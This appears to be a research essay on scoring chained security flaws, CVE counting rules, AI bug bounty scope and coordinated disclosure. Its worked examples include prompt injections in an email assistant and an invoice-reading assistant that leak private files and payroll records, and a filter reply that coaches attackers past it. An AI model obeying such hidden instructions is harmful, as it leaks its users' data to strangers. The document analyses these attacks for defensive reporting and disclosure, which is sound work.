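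In *Aggregating CVSS Base Scores for Semantics-Rich Network Security Metrics* (2012), Cheng, Wang and colleagues from Concordia University, George Mason and NIST examine how one flaw can make another easier to exploit. They describe two computers, where an attacker can reach the second only through the first. One has a flaw scored 7.6 that can be exploited from anywhere, and the other has a flaw scored 6.8 that requires access to the local network.

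| Method | 7.6 flaw comes first | 6.8 flaw comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Highest score | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Scores divided by 10, then multiplied | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 0.58 | 0.52 |

If the 7.6 flaw comes first, exploiting it puts the attacker on the local network that the other flaw requires. Cheng and colleagues therefore change the second flaw's access metric from "adjacent network" to "network", which raises its score to 7.6. The path then scores 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.58. This method removes an obstacle only where an analyst has recorded that an earlier step overcomes it, whereas FIRST's rule for chains combines metrics from different links wholesale.

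The method treats a base score divided by 10 as a success rate, which is a poor choice for flaws that are minor on their own. A base score includes impact, which has little bearing on whether a step will work. A flaw with no impact scores 0, so any path that requires it would have a success rate of 0 unless the analyst also adjusted its impact. Singhal and Ou's method avoids this problem because it uses only complexity.

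Cheng and colleagues also propose two measures that leave out impact. The first is the total effort an attacker needs, added up over all the steps, and the second is the skill needed for the hardest step. In one of their examples, a four-step path needs 4.8 units of effort and a skill level of 1.59. A five-step path to the same goal needs 8.5 units of effort and a skill level of 3.49, so the shorter path is easier on both measures.

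In simulations, their probabilities were closer to the share of attackers who reached the goal than an earlier method's were. But the networks, flaws and attackers were all artificial, because the researchers knew of no public dataset with enough real attack graphs.

### A healthcare assistant with fifteen routes of attack

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) apply path scoring to a product built around a language model. They model an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. A web application passes each question to an orchestrator, a program that plans the work, fetches health records, calls outside tools such as translators, and sends the results to the model. The attacker wants to interfere with medical care, leak health records, or block access to those records.

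For each attacker's goal, the researchers draw a tree of attack routes with possible defences attached. Every route has preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, followed by an execution step that uses it. The researchers designed the method for products still in development, which have no confirmed vulnerabilities to score. So for each step, they look for a published CVE entry that involves a similar technique and borrow its CVSS version 3.1 exploitability metrics. If several entries fit, they use the one that is easiest to exploit.

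When an attack on a language model had no matching entry, Nagaraja and Bahsi chose a vulnerability with similar preconditions, such as a failure to keep users' cached data apart, and adapted the metrics by analogy. For prompt flooding, in which an attacker overloads the model with requests, the closest entry had no official version 3.1 score, so they worked out the metrics themselves.

The prompt injection route shows how the scoring works. The attacker must first control what reaches the model, and the attack tree lists five ways to do that.

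| Way to control the model's input | What makes it harder | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hijack a user's computer | Nothing | 3.89 |
| Hijack a user's account | Needs low privileges | 2.84 |
| Be a malicious user | Needs low privileges | 2.84 |
| Intercept web traffic | High complexity | 2.22 |
| Steal an access key | Needs low privileges and user interaction | 2.07 |

An attacker will choose the easiest option, so the foothold gets the highest value among its options, 3.89. The injection also gets 3.89. When every step must succeed, the method takes the lowest value instead of multiplying the values, so the whole path gets 3.89. The researchers add impact only once, at the goal. The goal here is interfering with care, and the only impact they count is a high loss of integrity.

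Score = 3.89 + 6.42 × 0.56 = 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5

Of the fifteen routes across the three goals, thirteen score 7.5. Intercepting web traffic to interfere with care scores 5.9, and prompt flooding scores 6.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi say the scores cluster because the analysis focused on attacks that are easy to launch over a network and counted a single kind of loss for each goal. Those choices cap the score at 7.5, because the maximum exploitability in CVSS 3.1 is 3.89. The scores therefore can't be used to tell which of the thirteen routes is most dangerous.

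The researchers think the change in a score after adding defences is more useful than the score itself. They compare four sets of defences for the prompt injection route.

| Defences added | Path exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5, High |
| Protect users' computers | 2.84 | 6.5, Medium |
| Clean and separate the model's inputs | 2.22 | 5.9, Medium |
| Protect against all five footholds | 1.62 | 5.3, Medium |
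| The same, plus human approval of important actions | 1.62 | 5.3, Medium |

Protecting one of the five footholds does little because the attacker can use another. Cleaning the inputs helps against all five and takes less work than protecting each one. Comparing fixes in this way is a reasonable guide to where the attacker's routes converge.

The scores are less reliable as estimates of how much each defence helps. Human approval appears to add no protection in the last row because only the hardest stage counts, which was already the foothold. But a reviewer who caught half of the harmful recommendations would halve the attacker's success rate. Taking the lowest value also gives a path of ten equally hard steps the same score as a path with just one of those steps. The lowest value corresponds to Cheng and colleagues' measure of skill, not to a probability.

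The tree also places every prompt injection behind one of the five footholds, including injections hidden in an outside knowledge base. But an attacker who can edit the knowledge base does not need to hijack a user's account or computer. In EchoLeak, the attacker only had to send an email. Protecting all five footholds may therefore leave an easy route open, even though the score drops from 7.5 to 5.3.

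Another rule can understate the danger by rating the execution step as highly complex when at least half of the footholds are highly complex to obtain. In an example with two simple footholds, hardening one creates a tie and lowers the exploitability of the next step from 2.84 to 1.62, even though the attacker can still use the other foothold. Nagaraja and Bahsi call the tie rule conservative, but the cautious choice for a defender would be to assume low complexity.

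### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying the steps' separate success rates gives the wrong answer if success at one step changes the odds at the next, which is why the combined success rate in *Cascade* is uncertain. If each step's rate is measured only on attempts that got through the earlier steps, the product is exact by the chain rule of probability, with no assumption of independence. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) define the steps of a cyberattack this way in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. These rates are harder to measure than to define, however, and they acknowledge that their model neglects correlation between stages.

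Even a model that gives a good overall estimate may not show how flaws interact. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) links the steps of an attack in a simplified probability network. According to the paper, the network can estimate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but not how success at one step affects success at another. An analyst looking for amplifiers needs to know that effect.

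Paths that share a step also depend on each other, as the example with flaw S showed. Homer, Zhang and colleagues developed a method that accounts for shared steps in large graphs, and Singhal and Ou used an earlier version of it for their database example.

### Scores that are not probabilities

FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* about EPSS rules out using CVSS to combine the scores of several vulnerabilities. EPSS values estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw, not how often their attempts succeed. Attempts to exploit a flaw with an EPSS value of 1% might succeed every time.

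Measured success rates are a better source. In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) build attack graphs for groups of AI agents and take the success rates from published experiments where they can. They multiply the rates along each path, then rank the paths. They knew of no CVE catalogue equivalent for language models, so they started their own database, with 44 records covering 37 model versions. A success rate measured on one version may not hold for the next, so such a database needs constant retesting.

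Rough numbers can still support a decision if changing them doesn't change which repair is best. In Singhal and Ou's network, the 0.2 for the web server is a guess based on one CVSS metric, but patching the workstations protects the database better than patching the web server unless the true figure is above 0.72. An analyst could publish that threshold with the score, which would be more useful than adding a second decimal place.

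### Missing flaws and missing connections

A graph contains only the flaws and connections someone has put into it. Singhal and Ou's database has a risk of 0 after patching, which means no known path remains. An analyst can partly account for unknown flaws by adding an imaginary flaw to each component in turn and checking what it would expose. Cheng and colleagues mention a measure that counts how many unknown flaws a network could withstand. For AI products, prompt injection belongs in the graph from the start, since no vendor has eliminated it.

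In an attack graph, the connections between flaws are harder to supply than the flaws themselves. *Gotta Catch 'em All* (2023) identifies this as the main drawback of attack graphs, because existing databases do not readily show which vulnerabilities attackers can chain. In Google's case, an analyst would have needed a rule that a key published for a map also gives access to Gemini. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) explores using AI to write such rules from plain-language descriptions. The AI could suggest connections people overlook, but someone would still have to test whether each one works.

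### Who can calculate a path score

The calculation also needs facts about the particular installation. For example, the February 2026 attack on vLLM could work only on servers with a video model. NIST's *Measuring Security Risk in Enterprise Networks* includes the network's layout, security policy and firewall placement among the facts needed. Singhal and Ou expect the administrator to estimate how likely employees are to open a malicious page. A researcher who finds a flaw knows none of this about other people's systems, and the maker of software that customers install knows only the default settings.

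The organisation that runs a system is therefore usually the right one to score its attack paths. For a hosted product such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, that is largely the vendor, which controls the model, the filters and the list of approved domains. Microsoft could calculate the chance that an attack on Copilot succeeds, but each customer would have to judge the harm from losing its own files.

A public report should not present a path score as the severity of a flaw, because the same flaw would have a different score in every installation. The report could include a path score as an example if it described the installation. A finder can usefully publish the information that operators lack, namely what each flaw requires, what it gives the attacker, and how often the next step works with and without that flaw.

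## What counts as one reportable flaw, and what the report should say

When someone reports an AI flaw, a numbering authority decides whether the flaw gets a CVE identifier, and the vendor decides whether to accept the report and pay for it. Large vendors often make both decisions. OpenAI, for example, assigns identifiers for its own products under one policy and rewards finders under others.

Finders can contest a refused identifier. If the flaw is still private and the authority decides that no vulnerability exists, the finder can open a dispute with the CVE Program. If the flaw is public and the authority declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the organisation that supervises it has to decide instead. Vendors decide whether to pay rewards. Microsoft, for example, reserves the right to reject submissions at its "sole discretion".

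### How the CVE Program counts flaws

Under the CVE Program's current rules, which took effect on 25 August 2026, one vulnerability can contain several weaknesses. An authority therefore has to work out how many vulnerabilities a report describes before assigning identifiers.

The main test is whether a developer could fix each problem independently. If so, each should get its own identifier, as the three flaws in Anthropic's Git server did. If the authority assigning identifiers can't tell, it should assign only one. Conditions that cause a vulnerability only when they occur together also count as one. The CVE Program's example is a buffer overflow that happens only after an integer overflow, a sequence that MITRE's weakness catalogue treats as a chain.

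This rule works well for joint effects. Google's public keys and the Gemini interface that accepted them did no harm separately, so an authority could give the combination one identifier and score the harm it caused, instead of combining two scores of 0. Google's first reply, that the behaviour was intended, would also be hard to defend under the current rules. Authorities may treat a design as newly vulnerable when circumstances change, as when faster computers make an old encryption method unsafe. A map key that later gained access to private files seems similar.

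EchoLeak is harder to count. Microsoft could presumably have fixed the injection filter, the link removal and the list of approved domains separately, which suggests up to three identifiers. It issued one, perhaps because it judged that some of these weaknesses were not vulnerabilities on their own.

Under the rules, authorities should not count a problem as a vulnerability if it has no security impact, so most amplifiers will not qualify. But an authority that can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort should assign an identifier, so that people can at least refer to the problem. Authorities should also explain how identifiers are related when that makes their decisions clearer. If a fix leaves part of a vulnerability open, they may assign a new identifier to the remainder, as GitHub did when vLLM's address leak turned up on other routes.

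It is less clear how the rules apply to AI models. In October 2025 the programme's AI working group showed the board a draft playbook on when flaws in AI products should get identifiers. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the group thought that most problems arise in applications that use models rather than in the models themselves. NVIDIA, which releases models and so has an interest in the answer, makes the same case in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. It argues that adversarial prompts and poisoned training data look like vulnerabilities but don't fit the CVE definition.

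Assigning identifiers to applications makes sense when the flaw can be repaired in the application. But a new version of a model might follow injected instructions twice as often as the old one. That would make attacks more effective against every product that uses the model, and if only applications had identifiers, no record would describe the model.

Under one of the counting rules, if several products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, and nobody can use that functionality securely, the authority must assign a single identifier for all of them. By that rule, if no application can safely show untrusted text to a language model, all prompt injection vulnerabilities should share one identifier. In practice, cases such as EchoLeak get their own identifiers, which fits the view that a well-designed application can limit the damage.

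### What the bounty programmes accept

Vendors' reward programmes differ on prompt injection but largely agree on jailbreaks.

| Programme | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Google, AI products | Excluded as a content issue, but some injections that alter a victim's account qualify | Excluded |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Excluded if it affects only the attacker | Content issues excluded, though Microsoft accepts reports of them |
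| OpenAI, safety | Accepted if it makes a victim's agent do harm or leak data, and works at least half the time | Excluded, apart from occasional private programmes |
| Anthropic, infrastructure and code | Mixed outcomes in the Git server and Chrome cases | Excluded, with a separate address for reports |

Google's AI bug bounty excludes prompt injection in general but pays for certain results of it, including the theft of sensitive data. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are out of scope. But heise's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* notes that Google's list of qualifying bugs includes injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account, such as a doctored calendar entry that opens someone's smart shutters.

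Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* works similarly. It pays nothing for flaws rated Low or for attempts to extract the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Under Microsoft's severity guidelines, an injection is Critical if it steals another user's data without a click, and Important if the victim has to click. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, does not pay for reports showing only that untrusted text can influence its own Copilot's output.

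OpenAI (2026) launched its safety programme in March for problems that don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. The programme covers agent hijacking, and OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and have a discrete fix. Under a separate policy published the previous November, OpenAI (2025) assigns no identifiers for misconfigurations, informational findings or defence-in-depth fixes (extra layers of protection), and generally none for flaws on its own servers.

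Anthropic limits its main programme to infrastructure and code. It has tested its safeguards through other programmes, including the invitation-only one described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). More recently, it opened a programme for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking. It also proposed a scale for jailbreak severity, because developers and governments have not agreed on one.

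Some buyers pay for findings that vendors decline. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme covering several companies' models, offers $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails and $100 for extracting a system prompt, though it excludes some models from the system prompt bounty.

### One amplifier before each reviewer

To use the invented flaws A and B as a test case, suppose an AI assistant handles a company's incoming email. Flaw B is a prompt injection in which hidden text in a message makes the assistant send a private file to a stranger. A filter stops most attempts, so B works 5% of the time. Flaw A is that the assistant's automatic reply reveals which phrase the filter blocked. The reply contains no private data, but an attacker can use it to reword the message, which raises B's success rate to 60%.

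If each company had made this assistant, its reviewers would probably reach these decisions.

| Reviewer | A alone | B alone | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE numbering authority | Doubtful, no clear security impact | A vulnerability | Two identifiers if A counts, otherwise one |
| Google | Rejected, no qualifying impact | Accepted as data theft | Accepted as data theft |
| Microsoft | No reward | Critical | Critical |
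| OpenAI, safety programme | Rejected, no harm shown | Rejected, works too rarely | Accepted |
| Anthropic | In scope as a fault in code, but little to reward | Uncertain | Uncertain |

A finder could argue with the numbering authority, because the rule against counting the bypass of an imperfect filter has an exception for a specific vulnerability in how the developer built the filter. A reply that coaches the attacker might qualify. But Flaw A only partly satisfies the checklist published by the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which assigns identifiers for software in its field. It passes on whether the developer can fix it independently, but fails on whether the attacker gains something concrete, such as unauthorised data or the ability to run code.

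OpenAI's 50% threshold produces the strangest result, because A and B each fail it alone but pass it together. A finder who promptly reports each flaw would get two rejections, while one who keeps A private until B turns up would get a reward. The threshold is reasonable for screening out flukes, but it also encourages finders to withhold amplifiers.

At Microsoft, B qualifies without A, so A adds nothing to the reward. If a submission qualifies for several awards, Microsoft pays only the highest. It considers ease of exploitation when it sets severity, but B, which needs no click, is already Critical.

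Microsoft normally refuses reports of URL redirects, in which a trusted web address sends visitors on to another site, but it accepts one that combines with another vulnerability to produce something more severe. Other programmes could copy this exception. Extending it to all low-impact flaws would let programmes accept A, but only from a finder who already had B.

A flaw that amplifies another attack can also make someone else's report of that attack eligible. Microsoft counts membership inference as a vulnerability only if the attacker can be accurate enough, but gives no figure for this. In *Truth Serum*, poisoning the training data made membership inference far more accurate, so a reviewer might dismiss a report of the attack without poisoning and accept one with it. The accepted report would describe the inference attack, even if stopping the poisoning were the easier repair.

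### Transluce's three-part test

Evaluators outside the companies need rules of their own. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which the nonprofit dates to August 2026, covers flaws that it finds while testing AI systems. It treats a reproducible flaw as a security vulnerability if the flaw meets three conditions:

- It is clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable.
- Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete, near-term harm, and it would give them meaningful uplift.
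- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce puts ordinary cybersecurity vulnerabilities in the same category as a small minority of severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as jailbreaks that work on almost any request. It generally reports these to the developer before the public, then waits no more than 60 days to publish unless it and the developer agree on longer. It classes most other problems, such as flattery, deception or bad responses to users in distress, as behavioural flaws, and decides case by case whether to warn the developer about them first.

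Flaw A has a good chance of passing. Most people would agree that a filter's reply shouldn't reveal how to get past the filter, and a programmer could shorten the reply in minutes. The second condition suits amplifiers better than any CVE rule does, because "uplift" refers to how much a flaw helps an attacker. The harm still has to be concrete, so the finder must name flaw B, or at least show that injections against this assistant sometimes work.

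Flaw B is harder to classify. It threatens confidentiality, which normally puts a flaw in the security category, but nobody has a specific fix for a model's susceptibility to injected instructions. Read strictly, the third condition would make B a behavioural flaw and A a security vulnerability. This seems backwards because B causes the harm, but it is defensible as a rule about advance notice, since a private warning is most useful when the developer can act on it.

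Other amplifiers would fail the first condition. For example, developers wanted the loss figures in Google's fine-tuning interface, so people didn't widely agree that the figures were undesirable.

Transluce wrote its policy to be consistent with requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Under this requirement, evaluators must publish and follow a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover. Another evaluator could presumably meet it with a policy that treats amplifiers differently.

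### What the report should contain

Finders also need somewhere to describe how flaws connect. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for standard AI flaw reports that make problems easier to submit, reproduce and sort. It also calls for companies to accept reports of a broad range of flaws and protect researchers from legal action, and proposes shared infrastructure to pass reports on to everyone affected.

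For combinations, the most useful entry in the form is how often the bad output appears. Reporting that frequency with and without the other flaw shows how much one flaw amplifies the other, whereas a single frequency describes only one flaw. CVE records already have fields for most of the remaining information, although few were designed for it. The table shows how a finder could report flaw A using both the form and a CVE record.

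| Part of the report | Where it exists now | Entry for flaw A |
|---|---|---|
| Affected product and version | CVE record | The email assistant, with its version |
| Type of weakness | CVE record, which allows several | Error message that reveals sensitive information |
| Frequency | AI flaw report | B succeeds in 1 of 20 attempts without A and 12 of 20 with it |
| Enables | Free-text description in a CVE record | Prompt injections that the filter would usually stop |
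| Depends on | Configurations or scoring scenarios in a CVE record | Automatic replies to outside senders |
| Related flaws | Description and references in a CVE record | The identifier for B, if it has one |
| What remains after a fix | No standard place | B still works about 5% of the time |

"Enables" and "depends on" need separate entries because different people use them. A developer deciding how soon to repair flaw A needs to know what it enables. A customer needs to know what it depends on, because customers who have switched off automatic replies are not exposed.

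The frequency entry should also state how many attempts an attacker gets. An outside finder can measure A's effect by running one set of attempts while ignoring the assistant's replies. For many other flaws, only the vendor can run the comparison, because only the vendor can remove the flaw. In those cases, the finder should report the result with the flaw present and ask the vendor for the result without it.

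### Four ways to record the connection

A catalogue could handle A and B in at least four ways. The table shows what a customer looking up A would learn before and after the vendor repaired B.

| Design | While B is open | After B is repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Score each flaw alone | A has a score of 0 or no record | No change |
| Give the chain its own record | A and B together are serious | The record shows the problem as fixed |
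| Add an "enables" field | A scores low but helps prompt injections succeed | No change, and still true of the next injection |
| Re-score when a partner appears | A has a high score | A has a low score again |

Scoring each flaw alone takes no extra work, and it keeps one person's mistake from spreading to other records. But it understates the severity whenever the harm depends on a combination of flaws. If flaw A scores low on its own, the customer has no reason to fix it quickly, and the vendor may never hear about it again.

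A separate record for the chain shows the full harm, and is probably the best choice when researchers have demonstrated an attack that uses several products. But if A and B already have identifiers, a third makes two repairs look like three. Authorities may also assign identifiers only within their own scope, so it might be unclear who should assign one to a chain that runs through several vendors' products. The record also doesn't show what remains vulnerable after someone repairs part of the chain. For example, a customer who updated vLLM because of the February record would have needed a new record to find out that the leak remained on other routes.

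An "enables" field would take the analyst a few minutes per record, and the record format would have to change for software to read it. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys argued that CVE data should describe relationships between vulnerabilities when these affect real-world risk. The field would not help anyone set priorities if analysts filled it in carelessly, because nearly every memory leak "enables" memory corruption attacks. An analyst may also not know of another vulnerability that combines with this one when writing the record. Naming a kind of attack instead of a specific vulnerability avoids part of this problem, because the entry remains correct when someone finds a new example.

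Re-scoring would produce the most accurate number but require the most work. A company with 500 open flaws would have to check 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs, before counting combinations of three. Each raised score would be right only for customers who had both flaws, and it would have to be lowered again when the vendor fixed the other flaw. The CVE Program tells authorities to weigh the burden of an update against the value of the new information, so most would probably leave old records alone. Until somebody noticed the pair, the score would be as misleading as under the first design.

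The "enables" field is the best default because it takes little effort, stays valid after any one partner flaw is fixed, and gives customers what they need to re-score the flaws themselves. If records listed what each flaw gives an attacker and what it requires, software could match the two lists for the flaws on a particular server, so no one would have to examine 124,750 pairs. The field is unnecessary for pure joint effects, because the CVE counting rules already allow a single record with a single score.

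### Invented flaws and overloaded reviewers

Accepting amplifiers would add to the work of reviewers who already can't keep up. In August 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the security firm JFrog had examined 55 CVE entries from one GitHub repository, 54 of which AI had invented. The fake entries still reached the US government's vulnerability database, including six supposedly critical flaws in SQLite, a widely used database program.

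Genuine reports cause strain too. Some participants in the CVE Program's forum described report volumes at least ten times higher than before, with more duplicates and more polished accounts of flaws that don't exist. They said the main bottleneck was sorting and checking reports. If programmes invited everyone to report anything that might help some other attack, AI tools could produce such claims without limit.

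But a minimum severity would not have stopped JFrog's fakes. A company that worked through its flaws in order of score would have started with the invented SQLite ones. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the forum that AI-assisted reports can overstate severity, particularly when a model scores a flaw without assessing each metric. A severity threshold therefore rewards exaggeration and penalises an honest finder who reports that flaw A does nothing on its own.

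Requiring test evidence is a better filter. With 20 attempts in each condition, the finder of A and B would expect about 1 success without A and 12 with it. If A had no effect, a gap that large in its favour would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 4,000 tests. The vendor could repeat the test in 40 attempts. Weak amplifiers take much more work to prove. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level, a finder would need about 430 attempts in each condition. Finders would do most of the testing, but reviewers would still have to repeat a sample of it because a model can generate fake test results as easily as fake flaws.

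The CVE Program is trying a version of this with AI companies that find many vulnerabilities. Under the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, participants must supply reproducible evidence, check for duplicates and have a person validate each finding. Any public disclosure that then meets the assignment criteria should get an identifier, whatever its severity. Participants must not assign one if the flaw has no meaningful relevance in real installations. That condition could exclude an amplifier with no known partner, but there would be a reasonable case for giving A an identifier once its finder had shown B.

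People who work with the catalogue disagree about how much to change. NIST asked for advice on modernising the National Vulnerability Database in August 2026. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek replied in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional vulnerability management, and proposed four structural changes to rebuild the CVE system. At the July forum, participants ranked the record format among the areas most in need of work. Some wanted better ways to set priorities, while others wanted stability because they had no staff to spare for a new format.

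Even without a new format, a vendor could file each reproducible report it declines under what the flaw would give an attacker, and search that file whenever a new report arrives. When somebody reported B, a search for anything that weakens the injection filter would turn up A. The search would take reviewers a few minutes, and the finder of A would not have to discover B to get the automatic reply fixed.

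## Who should be told about a chain, and when

One company was responsible for both flaws in the email assistant, so its reviewers could file the reports on A and B together. When different organisations are responsible for the links of a chain, nobody keeps the reports together. The finder has to decide whom to tell, how much each needs to know and when to tell the public.

### A chain with three owners

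Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI assistant to read its suppliers' invoices. The firm rents the model from a developer and links it to the firm's files through a connector, a small program from a separate tool maker. A researcher discovers that anyone who sends the firm an invoice could have its payroll records emailed back. The attack works only because the firm, the developer and the tool maker each contribute a weakness.

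| Owner | Link | Why the owner might call it minor | Quickest repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model sometimes follows instructions hidden in a document | All models do this, and hidden text does no harm by itself | A filter on the developer's servers, ready in two weeks, which stops most attempts |
| Tool maker | The connector opens folders other than the one the user chose | Only the user's own assistant can ask it to, and the user may open those folders anyway | An update that takes a day to write, but which each customer must install |
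| Accounting firm | The assistant can email outsiders without approval | It saves time, and only staff give the assistant orders | A setting that takes minutes to change |

The tool maker and the firm are right only if no outsider can steer the assistant, and the developer is right only if the assistant can't reach anything valuable. None of them can check these conditions, because the developer has never seen the connector, the tool maker doesn't know which customers allow outgoing email, and the firm can't inspect either product.

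Publishing a fix for one flaw can also expose the rest of the chain. If the tool maker announces that the connector now refuses folders the user did not choose, readers can guess that someone found a way to make an assistant request such folders. They can then try the same attack on customers who haven't installed the update, including many the researcher doesn't know about.

### FIRST's guidelines, applied to the chain

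FIRST also publishes guidelines for disclosures that involve several parties, which it divides into finders, vendors, coordinators, defenders and users. It advises them to limit exposure before a fix is ready, prepare for a leak and bring in a coordinator when they need one.

The researcher has to start by identifying the parties, and FIRST's roles don't quite fit them. The developer and the tool maker are vendors, who repair products, and the accounting firm is a user, who installs the repairs. But the firm also owns a link in the chain, and it could stop the attack on itself the same day it was told. A researcher who followed the roles strictly would contact only the two vendors and let the firm find out from their advisories.

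Each owner then needs a report that describes the whole chain. An owner who hears only about its own link will probably set the report aside, as happened with Cyata's first report on Anthropic's Git server. But not every owner needs the complete attack. The tool maker can confirm the folder problem with an ordinary test, and the firm only needs to know which setting to change. The researcher can leave the firm's name out of the other two reports, since neither vendor needs it to fix its link.

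The owners also have to agree on dates. A staggered plan is better here than having everyone act together after two weeks, when the slowest repair is ready. The firm changes its setting on the first day and the developer turns on its filter on the fourteenth, and outsiders see neither change. The tool maker publishes its update last, because attackers can compare it with the old version and work out what changed. This delay leaves the connector's other customers exposed for almost two weeks longer than necessary to anyone who already knows about the folder problem. The tool maker should publish immediately if there is any sign of attacks.

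A coordinator is useful if an owner refuses to take part. The developer may say that how its model responds to text is not a security matter. OpenAI, for example, excludes jailbreaks and other problems with a model's behaviour from the policy under which it assigns CVE identifiers. A developer with a similar policy might leave its link out of the public record, and the tool maker's advisory would then have nothing to refer to. A coordinator can press the developer for an answer and look for other connectors with the same defect.

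Finally, the owners need a plan for a leak. If the chain becomes public on the fifth day, the tool maker should publish its update without waiting for the filter, and all three should tell customers to turn off unapproved outgoing email. They can write that notice on the first day.

### Who could coordinate it

CERT/CC is the most obvious choice, because a finder and several vendors can discuss a case together on its platform, VINCE. But vendors take part voluntarily, and the accounting firm isn't a vendor.

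Longpre, Klyman and colleagues propose a disclosure coordination centre for AI, mainly because one flaw often affects several developers' models. A finder would send the centre a single report, using their standard form, and the centre would pass it to everyone affected and help them agree when to publish. If the hidden instructions in the invoice also worked on three other developers' models, the researcher would not have to find the right contact at each company. The centre would also accept flaws that don't count as security vulnerabilities, so the researcher could report the developer's link in the chain there.

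The proposal is designed to send a report of one flaw to many owners, but a chain involves several owners who must each hear about their own flaw and how it connects to the others. The centre could do this if reports included what each flaw enables, but its staff would have to judge who needs to know.

Model developers have a narrower arrangement among themselves. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, an early, undated proposal, called for a process through which developers could tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement among its members to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The developer in the invented chain could use this agreement to warn competitors about the hidden instructions,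 but the warning would not reach the tool maker or the accounting firm.

In July 2026, the US government added another coordinator, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle that President Trump had ordered in June. The White House's announcement, *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), names the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War among the agencies behind it. These agencies want to reduce duplicate scanning, decide which flaws are most urgent and get repair instructions to government and industry. Reports enter through VINCE, where software sorts them for CERT/CC's analysts.

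A month after the clearinghouse launched, Cybersecurity Dive asked security experts about it. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, saw value in checking reports, removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected. But she said that CERT/CC had too few analysts for a programme of this size, and warned that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract hackers. She also objected to the Treasury's leading role, because researchers and vendors have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and CISA. Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, saw no need for the clearinghouse and would rather restaff CISA.

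Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the security firm Chainguard, expected finders to keep reporting to vendors first and to use Gold Eagle only when they knew that a flaw needed national coordination. This is a serious limitation for chains, because a finder won't know that a chain needs coordination until someone has noticed that its flaws combine. Until then, reports on the separate links will go to separate vendors, and no one at Gold Eagle will see them together.

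Even if a clearinghouse received both reports, removing duplicates would not reveal the connection, because the links in the chain are different defects. The clearinghouse could also search for flaws that could be chained, and few other places would have enough reports from different vendors to make the search worthwhile.

The number of coordinators is becoming a problem. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites in June to give important open-source projects a shared response team and a single disclosure process. IBM and Red Hat have a project called Lightwell, and Chainguard has one called Athena. If the connector in the invented chain were open source, Akrites might handle its flaw while the Frontier Model Forum's members discussed the model's flaw, and each group would know about only part of the attack.

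### How the PHP2Shell embargo broke

Disclosures that involve many parties are also hard to keep secret. In October 2026, the embargo on one of the largest disclosures in years failed two days before the planned date. It covered PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites.

An attacker could use either of the two PHP2Shell flaws without the other, so they were not a chain, but one of them looked minor for two years. In 2024 a developer noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory if a request reached the memory limit at the wrong moment. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), someone suggested that attackers might exploit this, but nobody found a way to do it, and more concrete problems took priority. The security team also couldn't agree on a fix, since every option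 risked breaking existing software or creating a new weakness.

On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack that exploited the same defect. OpenAI reported the defect on the same day, and Wiz reported further ways to exploit it on 24 August. The defect was no more dangerous than in 2024, but people now knew how to reach it.

Many organisations had to know before the public did. The PHP project publishes source code, and most users get PHP from a distributor such as Debian or Red Hat, which has to package each fix. In the interview *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, who worked on the response, says the team also helped adapt the fix for versions PHP no longer supports. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts, and firewall companies such as Cloudflare prepared rules to protect sites that would be slow to update.

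| Date in October (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20th, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers spread online, with the wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0 instead of 9.2 |
| 20th, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake and deletes it, but copies spread |
| 21st, over six hours before the release | Chainguard publishes its packaged version of the fix |
| 21st | PHP releases the fix, a day earlier than planned |

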